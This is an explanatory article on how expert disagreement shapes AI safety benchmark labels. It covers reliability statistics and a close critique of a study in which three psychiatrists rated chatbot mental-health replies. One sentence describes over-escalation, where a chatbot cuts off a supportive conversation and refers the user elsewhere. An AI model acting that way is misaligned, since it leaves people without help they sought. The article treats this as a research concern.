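# Expert disagreement in building AI safety benchmarks

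## How expert ratings become an answer key, and how disagreement is measured

An AI safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which developers, researchers and regulators use to measure how safely an AI system behaves. An item can be a prompt, a chatbot's reply or a whole conversation. A safety classifier is a model that sorts prompts or replies into safe and unsafe, usually so that a company can block or flag the unsafe ones. Both depend on human judgment, because someone has to decide which outputs are safe before a computer can count how often a system produces them. In mental health, medicine and biosecurity (the prevention of deliberate or accidental harm from biology), developers often give this work to expert raters, who have professional training in the field.

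Expert raters often disagree, even when they read the same reply under the same instructions. Some disagreements come from errors, such as a misread sentence or a vague instruction, and others come from different views of what good professional conduct requires. In either case, a developer who wants one correct answer per item has to decide how to resolve the disagreement, and that decision affects which systems look safe. Researchers are trying to work out when disagreement is a mistake to reduce and when a benchmark should show it.

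The answer matters outside research because the EU AI Act gives benchmarks a role in assessing high-risk systems and in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues point this out in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of about 110 studies of flaws in benchmarking.

### One item, from the definition of harm to the score

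In an invented item for a medical benchmark, a user tells a chatbot that they inject a prescribed weight-loss drug and want to double the dose before a wedding three weeks away. The chatbot describes the usual schedule for raising the dose, warns that a sudden jump often causes vomiting, and suggests calling the prescriber. The developer needs a label for this reply.

The developer has to define harm before anyone can rate the reply. The dosing schedule counts against the reply if harm means giving information that a person could act on dangerously, but if it means leaving a person without sound advice, the schedule and the warning are what make the reply good. A definition that covers missed warning signs makes the wedding relevant too, since a hurried wish to lose weight can point to an eating disorder. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*,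 reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 38% explicitly grounded their definitions or measures in an established framework, outside regulation or a societal standard.

The definition then goes into a rubric, the written criteria and scale that raters apply. A developer can have raters label each reply safe or unsafe, or score it from 1 to 5, and can count a useless reply as safe, unsafe or something else. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate phones, has a separate label for actions that were incomplete, malformed or aimed at the wrong target, so that an agent doesn't get credit for safety merely by failing. Developers also need to justify the numbers on a scale. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. For their own demonstration benchmark,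 on mental health conversations with American teenagers, they worked with experts to turn four clinical action levels into severity weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. One case at the top level therefore counts as much as ten cases two levels down. Another panel could have chosen weights that were closer together, which would have changed the systems' scores even if their replies stayed the same.

Next the developer recruits raters, and "expert" covers a wide range of people. The two experts in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* were product-operations professionals from the internet industry who knew mobile apps well. The annotators in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), a benchmark for models that both read and generate images, had backgrounds in AI safety. For the weight-loss item, a developer might recruit an endocrinologist, a pharmacist and a therapist who treats eating disorders, or three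 endocrinologists. The three endocrinologists would probably agree more. Raters then train, usually by going through the rubric together, scoring practice items and discussing their differences. Jafari, Rust and colleagues held a 90-minute session of this kind for three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). Such a session can clear up a badly worded criterion, but it can also pull raters toward the view of whoever leads it, and the developer can't tell from the ratings alone which happened.

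When the raters work alone, the developer controls what they see. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* hid the name of the model, the reference label, the automated score and the other expert's judgment, which keeps raters from copying one another or favoring a brand. But hiding too much can make a case harder to judge. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* agreement was weakest on malicious image edits, because an edited picture does not always show what its maker intended. The three clinicians who judge the weight-loss reply have the same difficulty, because they see only one exchange and don't know the user's weight, history or prescriber.

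Suppose the endocrinologist and the pharmacist give the reply 4 out of 5 and the therapist gives it 2. The developer needs a reference label, the single answer that the benchmark will treat as correct, which many papers call ground truth. A majority vote would label the reply safe. A rule that any low score is decisive would label it unsafe, and an average of 3.3 could lead to either label, depending on the pass mark. Some developers send splits to adjudication, in which the raters discuss the item or a further expert decides. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) reports this step in unusual detail. Two annotators chose between allow, warn, review and refuse for 27,819 cases and agreed on 23,787 of them, or 85.5%. The other 4,032 went to adjudication, along with 932 cases on which the annotators agreed but a separate model's assessment differed. Other developers exclude borderline cases by setting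 minimum agreement levels, as Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Between Rigor and Reality*.

In a benchmark, the developer compares a system's behavior with the labels and reports the score as a percentage. If 30 of 200 items had split ratings, up to 15 percentage points of a system's score depend on how the developer settled the splits. In a classifier's training data, the reply about the injection is labeled "safe", and the therapist's rating of 2 is left out. The developer may also use an LLM judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of a person. Yu and colleagues did so for their teenage mental health benchmark and checked 30 of the judge's labels against an expert's. The labels matched exactly 77% of the time and differed mainly where the expert had inferred a meaning that the message did not state.

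These choices are why researchers call disagreement over safety labels sociotechnical, meaning that technical choices and people, professions and institutions produce it together. The therapist's 2 partly reflects clinical training that makes eating disorders salient, a rubric that did not specify whether a missed warning sign counts, an interface that showed a single exchange, and a developer's decision to invite a therapist. Changing any of these could widen the split, close it or keep it out of the data. Sociotechnical disagreement is not always principled, since a tired rater or an ambiguous criterion can also contribute to it. Yu and colleagues apply the term to safety itself, because a judgment of a model depends on who will use it and how. For example, the chemical knowledge that makes a model a good tutor also makes it useful to someone planning harm. Eriksson and colleagues make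 the more general point that humans always help create a benchmark's ground truth, even if the benchmark later runs without human intervention.

### A fault to repair, or a finding about safety

How developers respond to low agreement depends on how they interpret it. Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University asked about this and about benchmark maintenance when they interviewed five people who had developed or maintained safety benchmarks for generative AI. The interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between November 2025 and January 2026. Four participants worked in industry at the time and one in academia, and their specialties were evaluation methods, mental health, bias and toxicity, human well-being, and pluralism. The interviews began with broad questions about the participants' own practice. Three of the researchers then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes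 into themes.

The participants described inter-rater reliability, the consistency with which different raters judge the same items, as a persistent difficulty, and two of them treated it as an obstacle to overcome. The mental health developer said that even clinical psychiatrists struggle to agree on what is harmful within their own field. To improve agreement, his team used training sessions, large group discussions that were very hard to schedule, and several rounds of annotation. The specialist in evaluation methods called reliability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity", which is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. He had found serious reliability problems even in much-cited image classification benchmarks, where anyone can check a label by looking at the picture, and he expected worse in safety benchmarks. On this view, if two competent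 raters cannot reproduce each other's labels, a model's score against those labels has no clear meaning.

The developer who works on pluralism attributed low agreement to the subject itself. "Safety is definitely a subjective thing," she said, citing stereotypes, which differ between Western countries and other parts of the world. On this view, a benchmark should cover the whole distribution of perspectives, and forcing raters to agree would remove the differences it ought to record. Li and colleagues describe the two positions as treating disagreement as a bug or as a feature.

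Much of the dispute is about whether an item has a correct answer. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) works out what follows if it does. Two experts who answer the same question differently cannot both be right. If they agree on everything, they may still share the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't establish their accuracy. Disagreement implies error only if the test has a correct answer key, which is a safe assumption for the maximum licensed dose of a drug but much less safe for whether a chatbot should discuss dose schedules with a stranger who is in a hurry. The possibility of shared mistakes also matters for the "bug" view, because several rounds of discussion can lead raters to agree on a wrong answer.

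A third possible cause of low agreement is the set of categories. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit of safety data across languages, found its lowest agreement, 0.13 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect, in a Kenyan collection of extreme speech. The collection's creators had recruited local fact-checkers in order to have annotators who knew the community, and they reported the figure openly. The audit treats such values as "evidence about taxonomies, not about annotators", meaning that the categories may not fit the speech. A developer can fix a poorly fitting taxonomy, but not by retraining the raters.

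Both views can hold within one dataset. Group discussion may well resolve disagreements caused by unclear wording and leave others standing. Items on which qualified raters still differ after applying the same rubric are contested items, and the choice between "bug" and "feature" arises only for these. The interviews can't establish how many developers lean toward each view. Li and colleagues recruited their five participants through professional contacts and social media, and people describing their own work have a reason to make it sound competent. Two participants support the first view, and one most clearly supports the second.

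In the same interviews, only the specialist in evaluation methods reported regularly updating his benchmark. He gave each dataset an estimated expiry date because published prompts soon end up in the training data of new models. The other four had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to, citing cost and a lack of incentive. The bias and toxicity developer had meant to maintain his benchmark but never learned whether anyone was using it, and the mental health developer could not easily obtain new data. Several of them expected the meaning of safety to shift over the years and between communities, but they worried more about leaked test items and about benchmarks on which every model now scores close to the top. The industry participants did not use published benchmarks to evaluate their own companies' systems. They relied on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures),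 user logs and user feedback, which they could continually renew. Li and colleagues conclude that benchmarks need regular information from deployed systems, and they suggest that a standards body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could collect it.

If nobody reviews a label like the one on the weight-loss reply, one panel's judgment from one date stays in force. Prescribing practice changes, so a clinician who rejects the label three years later may be following newer guidance.

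### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is misleading when one label is rare. Artstein, a computational linguist, describes a task in which annotators look for passages about the renaming of genes in a text of about 19,000 words and symbols, of which only about 200 belong to such passages. If two annotators each mark 200 words or symbols but never the same ones, they still agree on 98% of the text. Safety data often have the same imbalance, with a few harmful replies among many harmless ones.

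Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own proportions of safe and unsafe labels but assigned them at random. Suppose two clinicians each call 90 of 100 replies safe and 10 unsafe, and they agree on 86. Chance alone would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is 0.04 / 0.18, or 0.22. Kappa is low because the clinicians rarely agree on which replies are unsafe. Of the 17 replies that at least one clinician called unsafe, both called only 3 unsafe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* reports almost the same raw agreement, 85.0%, but a kappa of 0.748. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 40%, compared with 82% for the clinicians. Readers therefore can't tell from a raw agreement of about 85% alone whether kappa is weak or respectable.

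Kappa also helps identify which items in a dataset are hard to rate. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* reports an average kappa between pairs of raters of 0.85 for one broad class of items and 0.74 for another. Within the second class, the average fell to 0.63 for the malicious image edits whose intent was hard to see.

*Diagnostic Performances of an Occupational Burnout Detection Method Designed for Healthcare Professionals*, a reliability study with four raters, describes two problems with kappa's correction for chance. A prevalence problem arises when ratings are concentrated in one category, which raises the expected agreement and lowers kappa. A bias problem arises when raters use the categories at clearly different rates. Statisticians have proposed adjusted versions of kappa for each problem. Plain kappa also ignores the distance between ratings, which is a serious defect for a rating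 scale because a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as much as one between 1 and 5.

Krippendorff's alpha deals with distance and with any number of raters. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives its general form as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, the average distance between scores that different raters gave the same item. Dₑ is the expected disagreement, the average distance between any two scores in the whole dataset, regardless of item. The analyst chooses how to measure distance. For unordered labels, it is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For scores with equal steps, the "interval" version squares the difference between the scores. The R package *krippendorffsalpha* implements this version among others. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when two scores for the same item are as far apart, on average, as two scores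 drawn at random from the whole dataset. It is negative when scores for the same item are even farther apart, which Krippendorff attributes to systematic disagreement or sampling error.

In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, a 2008 survey of these coefficients, Artstein and Poesio argue that versions that account for how far apart two labels are suit many annotation tasks better than plain kappa, but make a given value even harder to interpret.

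### The intraclass correlation and mean absolute deviation

Medical and psychological researchers more often use the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which expresses reliability as a share of variance. ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, split the variance of a set of ratings into three parts. Some of it comes from real differences between the items; call this I. Some comes from raters who are stricter or more lenient across the board; call this R. The remainder, E, covers random error and cases in which a particular rater reacts unusually to a particular item. The reliability of one rater's score is then

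ICC(2,1) = I / (I + R + E)

In ICC(2,1), the 2 means that every rater judges every item and that the raters represent a larger population of similar people. The 1 means that the coefficient applies to scores from a single rater. An ICC(2,1) of 0.30 means that 30% of the variance in those scores reflects differences between the items.

If the benchmark will use the average of k raters, the rater-related variance shrinks accordingly:

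ICC(2,k) = I / (I + (R + E) / k)

ICC(2,k), the averaged version, is nearly always higher than the single-rater ICC. A panel with a single-rater ICC of 0.30 has an ICC(2,k) of 0.56 for the average of three raters and 0.81 for the average of ten, although individual raters agree no more than before. A high ICC(2,k) means that another panel of the same kind and size would produce similar averages, which can happen even when raters within each panel disagree deeply. A benchmark paper that reports only ICC(2,k) can therefore hide how much its experts disagreed.

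Both formulas above measure absolute agreement, because they count R as error. The consistency version leaves R out and measures only whether raters order and space the items alike. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, compare the two versions to check whether raters differ in strictness. If the values are nearly the same, the raters have no systematic difference in level. If the consistency version is clearly higher, some raters are stricter than others, and Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both.

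Mean absolute deviation (MAD) is a simpler measure. It is the average distance of an item's ratings from their mean. The weight-loss reply, with scores of 4, 4 and 2, has a mean of 3.33 and a MAD of 0.89 points. Because MAD is calculated for each item, a developer can use it to find where disagreement is concentrated, for instance in one type of risk or in one model's replies. MAD does not correct for chance agreement, and its size depends on the length of the rating scale.

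### How strictness alone can make alpha negative

Suppose rater A gives four replies the scores 4, 4, 5 and 5, and rater C gives the same replies 2, 2, 3 and 3. The two raters rank the replies identically, but C scores each one two points lower.

For the interval version of alpha, the squared difference on every reply is 4, so Dₒ is 4. The eight scores are 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. They form 28 pairs with an average squared difference of 2.86, which is Dₑ. Alpha is 1 − 4 / 2.86, or −0.40. It is negative because two scores for the same reply are farther apart, on average, than two scores drawn at random. A random draw sometimes picks two scores from the same rater, and those are always close together.

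The four replies have mean scores of 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the variance of these means, I, is 1/3. The two raters have mean scores of 4.5 and 2.5, and the variance of these means, R, is 2. E is 0 because the gap between the raters never varies. ICC(2,1) is therefore 1/3 divided by (1/3 + 2), or about 0.14, and ICC(2,k), for the average of the two raters, is 0.25. The consistency version of the ICC, which leaves R out, is a perfect 1.

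A negative alpha can thus come from a difference in strictness alone. It can also come from opposite rankings. If the second rater had given 5, 5, 4 and 4, the two raters would have had the same average but opposite rankings, and alpha would have been −0.75. The sign of alpha is the same in both cases, but they can be distinguished by comparing the raters' averages or by comparing the consistency and agreement versions of the ICC.

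Whether to remove differences in strictness depends on how the ratings will be used. If each rater's own average is subtracted from their scores, A and C agree perfectly and alpha becomes 1. This does little harm when a developer only wants to know which of two chatbots replies better, since A and C would pick the same one. But if the developer sets a pass mark of 4, A passes all four replies and C fails all four. Strictness therefore affects the results of benchmarks that report pass rates, as 79% of those in the review by Yu and colleagues mainly or solely do. C might have misread the scale, or might have carefully judged that none of the replies is good enough for a patient. Someone would have to ask C to find out, because no coefficient can distinguish between these explanations.

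### How a narrow range of scores lowers reliability

Kappa compares disagreement with the agreement expected by chance, alpha with the spread of all the scores, and the ICC with the differences between items. When the items are more alike, chance agreement rises and the scores vary less, so the coefficients fall even if the raters are as careful as before.

Two small sets of ratings show this. In the first, one rater scores four replies 1, 1, 5 and 5, and a colleague scores them 1, 2, 5 and 4. In the second, the scores are 4, 4, 5, 5 and 4, 5, 5, 4. Both pairs match on two replies and differ by one point on the other two, so percent agreement is 50% and MAD is 0.25 for each. Yet interval alpha is 0.93 for the first pair, who saw very bad and very good replies, and 0.13 for the second, who saw only decent ones. ICC(2,1) is 0.94 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

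| Scores for four replies | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Interval alpha | ICC(2,1) | ICC(2,k) | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 5, 5 and 2, 2, 3, 3 | 0% | 0 | −0.40 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 3, 3, 5, 5 and 1, 1, 3, 3 | 0% | −0.33 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 5, 5 and 1, 2, 5, 4 | 50% | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 4, 4, 5, 5 and 4, 5, 5, 4 | 50% | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

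The top two rows show the same effect in the strictness example. The raters are two points apart in both rows, but the replies differ more from one another in the second, and alpha rises above zero. Kappa falls in the second row because both raters now use the score 3, but never for the same reply.

Researchers who study workplace appraisal call this range restriction. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* describes simulations by Sackett and colleagues in which range restriction made reliability estimates substantially too low, by an amount that depended on how the restriction arose. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, warn that a low ICC can reflect poor agreement, but also too little variety among the items, or too few items or raters. They advise using at least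 30 varied items and at least three raters.

The effect matters for safety work because a well-trained chatbot gives mostly acceptable replies. If nearly all of them deserve a 4 or a 5, a low coefficient partly reflects how similar the replies are. The ratings in such a set still cannot separate a slightly better reply from a slightly worse one, so the low value matters to anyone who wants to rank similar systems. But the experts may still agree closely, and MAD or a plain table of the scores will show whether they do. Conversely, a developer who deletes the borderline items keeps the plainly good and plainly bad ones, which widens the spread of scores and raises reliability, but also makes the test easier.

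### What counts as good agreement

Researchers usually describe a coefficient with a word, but they follow conflicting conventions. For kappa, the burnout study uses the Landis and Koch scale, where 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect. *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research* uses a stricter scale, where values above 0.40 are weak, above 0.60 moderate and above 0.80 strong. A kappa of 0.65 is therefore substantial in one paper and moderate in the other.

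For the ICC, Koo and Li call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. Jafari and colleagues use Cicchetti's guidelines, which call values below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good and 0.75 or above excellent. An ICC of 0.45 is therefore fair under Cicchetti's guidelines but poor under Koo and Li's. For alpha, the customary thresholds attributed to Krippendorff are 0.80 for good reliability and 0.67 for the lowest acceptable level. But Koo and Li state that no standard values for acceptable reliability exist, and Liljequist and colleagues say that whether an ICC is good enough should depend on the intended use. For example, a filter that sends doubtful messages to a human reviewer can use less reliable ratings than a benchmark that a company uses to make a release decision.

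The choice of coefficient can matter more than the choice of threshold. Ten Hove and colleagues note that reliability for the same dataset can be labeled anything from poor to almost perfect, depending on the coefficient, and that someone who wants to defend a rating procedure could search for the coefficient that gives the best result. Small samples also make the label uncertain. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, the 95% confidence interval for kappa on the 40 borderline cases ran from 0.57 to 0.91, or from moderate to almost perfect on the Landis and Koch scale. Koo and Li ask researchers to name the exact form of the ICC and to judge reliability by the confidence interval instead of the single estimate.

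Safety benchmarks often report less than this. Yu and colleagues found that 94% of the 210 they reviewed acknowledged some uncertainty, typically in a disclaimer. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* found few figures for agreement within individual languages in the multilingual data it covered. The audit accepts one reason for the gap, which is that having a second annotator label every item exposes another person to abusive material. It also notes that this concern is greatest for the languages with the fewest annotators, so their labels are checked least.

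## The study in which psychiatrists could not agree on safe chatbot replies

Jafari and colleagues tested whether ratings from well-qualified experts can serve as ground truth for chatbots that talk to people about their mental health. They presented the work in 2026 at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Three certified psychiatrists scored the same 360 replies with the same rubric. The researchers measured how closely the scores agreed, then interviewed each psychiatrist. Agreement was poor on every scale, and the researchers concluded that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle rather than by mistake. The poor agreement is well documented, but the explanation is less certain, and one argument for it depends on reading two of the scales backwards.

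### The replies, the rubric and the raters

The researchers wrote the user messages themselves, so none came from real patients. The messages covered ten risk types, each defined by a harm that a bad reply might do, such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions or reinforcing a distorted body image. Each risk type had nine messages, one for each combination of three levels of clinical severity and three levels of directness, meaning how openly the user describes the symptoms. Psychiatrists supervised the severity levels, which drew on established instruments such as the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90 messages, which gave 360 replies, or 36 per risk type.

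The psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Two were about safety: the severity of potential harm and the likelihood that a user would act on harmful content. Six were about quality: correctness, relevance, active listening, empathy and validation, actionability and encouragement, and boundaries and ethical disclaimers. The boundaries factor covered how clearly a reply conveyed the chatbot's role and limits, and whether it recommended professional help when the user needed it. The psychiatrists saw a written description of each score level next to the reply, but not the name of the model.

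The researchers chose psychiatrists with different backgrounds. Rater A had four years of clinical experience and treated children and adolescents, both in a hospital and as outpatients. Rater B had thirteen years of experience with adult outpatients. Rater C had eight years of experience with children, adolescents and adults. All three listed a biopsychosocial orientation, which looks for biological, psychological and social causes together, and only Rater C also listed a cultural one. After practicing with the rubric in the 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists worked alone and produced 8,640 scores. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes.

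### Agreement by factor

The table shows the three reliability coefficients for each factor and each psychiatrist's average score.

| Factor | ICC(2,1) | ICC(2,k) | Alpha | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
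| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight single-rater values are poor under Cicchetti's guidelines. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises six factors to "fair" but leaves boundaries and likelihood of harm "poor". Every alpha is well below 0.67, the customary minimum. Four alphas are negative, but only the one for boundaries is clearly so, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.244 to −0.160. The other three intervals include zero. Jafari and colleagues nonetheless interpret all four as systematic disagreement worse than chance.

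A tended to give the highest scores, averaging 4.19 over all factors, compared with 3.76 for B and 3.64 for C. A scored higher than C in 52% of comparisons, lower in 15% and the same in 33%. The split between B and C was much more even, with B higher in 37% of comparisons and C in 31%.

On boundaries, C was strict about nearly every reply, giving a 2 to 332 of the 360 (92%), while A used 3, 4 and 5. A gap in strictness alone can make alpha negative. Jafari and colleagues write that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low, citing the 2s that C gave to 96% of the replies A had scored 4 (163 of 170). But C also gave a 2 to 89% of the other replies (169 of 190), so C's scores varied little with A's.

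The published averages show that differences in the psychiatrists' strictness account for most of their disagreement on boundaries. If each psychiatrist had given every reply their own average score, the mean absolute deviation (MAD) would have been 0.69 points. The reported MAD was 0.76 for Grok-4's replies and averaged 0.77 for the other models. On active listening, the same calculation gives only 0.14, while the reported values were 0.48 and 0.33, so most of that disagreement was about particular replies.

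Disagreement also varied by model. Across all factors, MAD ranged from 0.50 for Llama 3.2 to 0.55 for Grok-4. The psychiatrists disagreed more about Grok-4's replies than about other models' on empathy and actionability, but slightly less on the two harm factors. GPT-5's replies divided them most on boundaries, with a MAD of 0.92. Jafari and colleagues conclude that reliability measured on one model's replies may not hold for another's. If so, a developer could not reuse an old agreement figure for a new model.

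### Three clinical outlooks

In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different way of judging a reply. Jafari and colleagues call these ways frameworks.

Rater A put safety first and began by asking of each reply, "could this hurt someone?" A generally passed replies that avoided active harm, even if they offered little therapeutic help, and did not mark them down for missing a chance to engage the user. The researchers attribute A's high scores to this approach.

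Rater B cared most about engagement, and said that empathy and actionability decide whether a person goes on to seek help. B counted a reply as a failure if it was technically safe but so cold or generic that the user would close the chat and not try again. The researchers link this view to B's intermediate scores.

Rater C emphasized cultural context. Advice that suits one community may be wrong for another, and a chatbot lacks information about how isolated its user is, whom the user could consult or what care is available. C therefore considered an explicit warning essential, and gave high marks on boundaries only if the reply included a reminder that it came from an AI and not a professional. C was surprised by how few replies did. Rater A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not present itself as therapy.

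The ratings fit C's account of boundaries well. C's average rating was 2.13, so the 28 replies that did not get a 2 averaged about 3.6. C seems to have applied something close to a yes-or-no rule, which most replies failed.

Jafari and colleagues argue from these results that the disagreement is principled. The psychiatrists had similar training and the same instructions, their scores differed in consistent directions, and each could give clinically defensible reasons for their scores. The researchers infer that the gaps reflect incompatible views of good care, and that better calibration could not remove them. If they are right, averaging A's 4 and C's 2 would produce a 3 that represents neither psychiatrist's standard.

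The raters' outlooks are less clearly linked to their scores on the other factors. Putting safety first could just as easily have made A the strictest rater. The researchers associate a safety-first approach with over-escalation, in which a chatbot ends a supportive conversation and refers the user elsewhere, and a psychiatrist who favored such referrals might have failed many of the replies that A passed. The rubric also had no factor for cultural fit, which was C's main concern, so that concern could affect the scores only indirectly. B's averages on the eight factors all fell between 3.54 and 3.96, and B's scores for empathy and boundaries had a correlation of 0.90. Those numbers would also fit a rater who formed one overall impression of each reply and repeated it across the factors, which psychologists call a halo effect.

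The researchers interviewed the psychiatrists after the ratings, and the interview guide included a question about why a psychiatrist's scores had differed from the others'. Most professionals will give a coherent reason when asked such a question, whether or not it guided them at the time. The researchers also analyzed the transcripts to explain the patterns in the scores, using a coding scheme that included a contrast between "safety-first" and "empowerment-focused" raters. The three outlooks are therefore plausible explanations, but the study did not test them on new ratings.

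### The direction of the harm scales

Jafari and colleagues support their interpretation of psychiatrist C's ratings with the two harm factors, on which higher scores mean more potential harm. C gave the highest scores on both, averaging 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. In their view, C saw the replies as both more dangerous and less therapeutic than the other psychiatrists did, which suggests that C applied a unified clinical framework.

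The rubric in the paper's appendix defines the scales the other way around. For severity, 1 means death or irreversible harm is likely, and 5 means no foreseeable harm. For likelihood, 1 means a user would almost certainly act on the harmful content, and 5 means the reply has no harmful content or clearly discourages harmful action. The raters could see these descriptions when scoring. The averages also make sense only if higher scores mean safer replies, since all three psychiatrists would otherwise have judged most replies close to lethal while scoring their correctness at around 4.

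C therefore found the replies the least harmful, and B, the engagement-centered rater, found them the most harmful. C's low overall average comes from low scores on boundaries and empathy. On the other six factors, C averaged 4.01 and B 3.82. C's scores can still be coherent, because a psychiatrist can believe that a reply will do no harm and also that it should have said it came from a machine. But they don't show the general severity toward chatbots that the researchers describe, and the order of leniency from A to B to C does not hold for safety. The mistake does not affect the reliability coefficients, because they don't depend on which end of the scale is good.

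Severity and likelihood scores had a correlation of 0.91, much of which comes from the rubric. A reply with no harmful content deserves a 5 on both scales, so a careful rater who saw mostly harmless replies would give nearly identical scores on the two. Jafari and colleagues instead take the correlation as evidence that the psychiatrists relied on an overall sense of risk and did not separate the two factors.

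Most of the replies do seem to have been harmless. C's average of 4.78 on likelihood means that C gave at least 78% of them the top score. Such a narrow range of scores lowers reliability coefficients, which is probably part of the reason the alphas on the harm factors were near zero. The same three people might have reached much higher alphas on a set that included some plainly dangerous replies. But a narrow range does not explain the result on boundaries, where A's and C's averages were 1.69 points apart.

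### Suicide, self-harm and the older record

Jafari and colleagues report that psychiatrists disagreed most on the items most critical to safety, those about suicide and self-harm. If this is right, expert labels are least reliable where a wrong label could do the most harm. Their figures for the ten risk types follow.

| Risk type | MAD (points) |
|---|---|
| Reinforces hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Supports suicidal ideation | 0.598 |
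| Supports non-suicidal self-harm | 0.566 |
| Colludes with delusions | 0.564 |
| Reinforces hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Encourages avoidance | 0.492 |
| Supports continued substance use | 0.482 |
| Reinforces obsessive behaviors | 0.475 |
| Reinforces distorted body image | 0.469 |
| Punishes ADHD behaviors | 0.461 |

The psychiatrists disagreed marginally more about hallucinations than about suicidal ideation, and about as much on the two psychosis categories as on the two covering suicide and self-harm. Disagreement was slightly higher for those four than for the other six, but the whole range was only 0.14 points, so they disagreed almost as much about ADHD as about suicide. The average MAD for every risk type was a little above 0.44, which is the MAD when two of three raters agree and the third is one point away.

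The gap between suicidal ideation and ADHD was 0.137 points, which the researchers found statistically significant (confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256, p = 0.022). That is reasonable evidence if they planned this comparison in advance. But if they chose a pair near the extremes after seeing the data, the result would not be significant once corrected in the standard way for the 45 possible pairs of the ten risk types.

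The individual replies support the claim better. Seven of the ten replies with the most disagreement, including the top six, were about suicide or self-harm, although these two risk types made up only a fifth of the dataset. The highest MAD, 1.14, was for a Grok-4 reply to a high-severity message about self-harm. Disagreement was also somewhat greater for high-severity messages (0.55) than for low-severity (0.51) or moderate ones (0.50). The psychiatrists disagreed moderately on most risk types but sharply on a few replies about suicide and self-harm.

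Psychiatrists also disagree when they diagnose patients. In the field trials for DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, clinicians separately assessed the same patients. In *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the new edition, Seemüller reports kappas of 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder and 0.40 for alcohol use disorder, and calls the result for major depression "very disappointing". These values cannot be compared directly with an ICC for chatbot replies, because patients with different disorders differ far more than 360 mostly acceptable replies do. But they make it unrealistic to expect near-perfect agreement from three psychiatrists on a new task.

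The record on suicide is weaker still. Jafari and colleagues cite a 2016 meta-analysis by Large and colleagues of suicide risk assessment among psychiatric patients, which found that results varied between studies and had not improved over time. This history suggests that the psychiatrists could have disagreed without being careless or holding different values, because scoring a reply to a suicidal user requires guessing what the user will do next. Two psychiatrists who want the same outcome can guess differently, and because the users are invented, nobody can find out who was right.

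### Whether the psychiatrists disagreed on principle

The scores lean in a consistent direction, so the psychiatrists were not rating at random. This does not establish that they had principled reasons, because a rater who misreads a scale is also consistent. Jafari and colleagues rely on the interviews for evidence of such reasons, and on boundaries the interviews do show a real difference of opinion about whether a chatbot must always say what it is.

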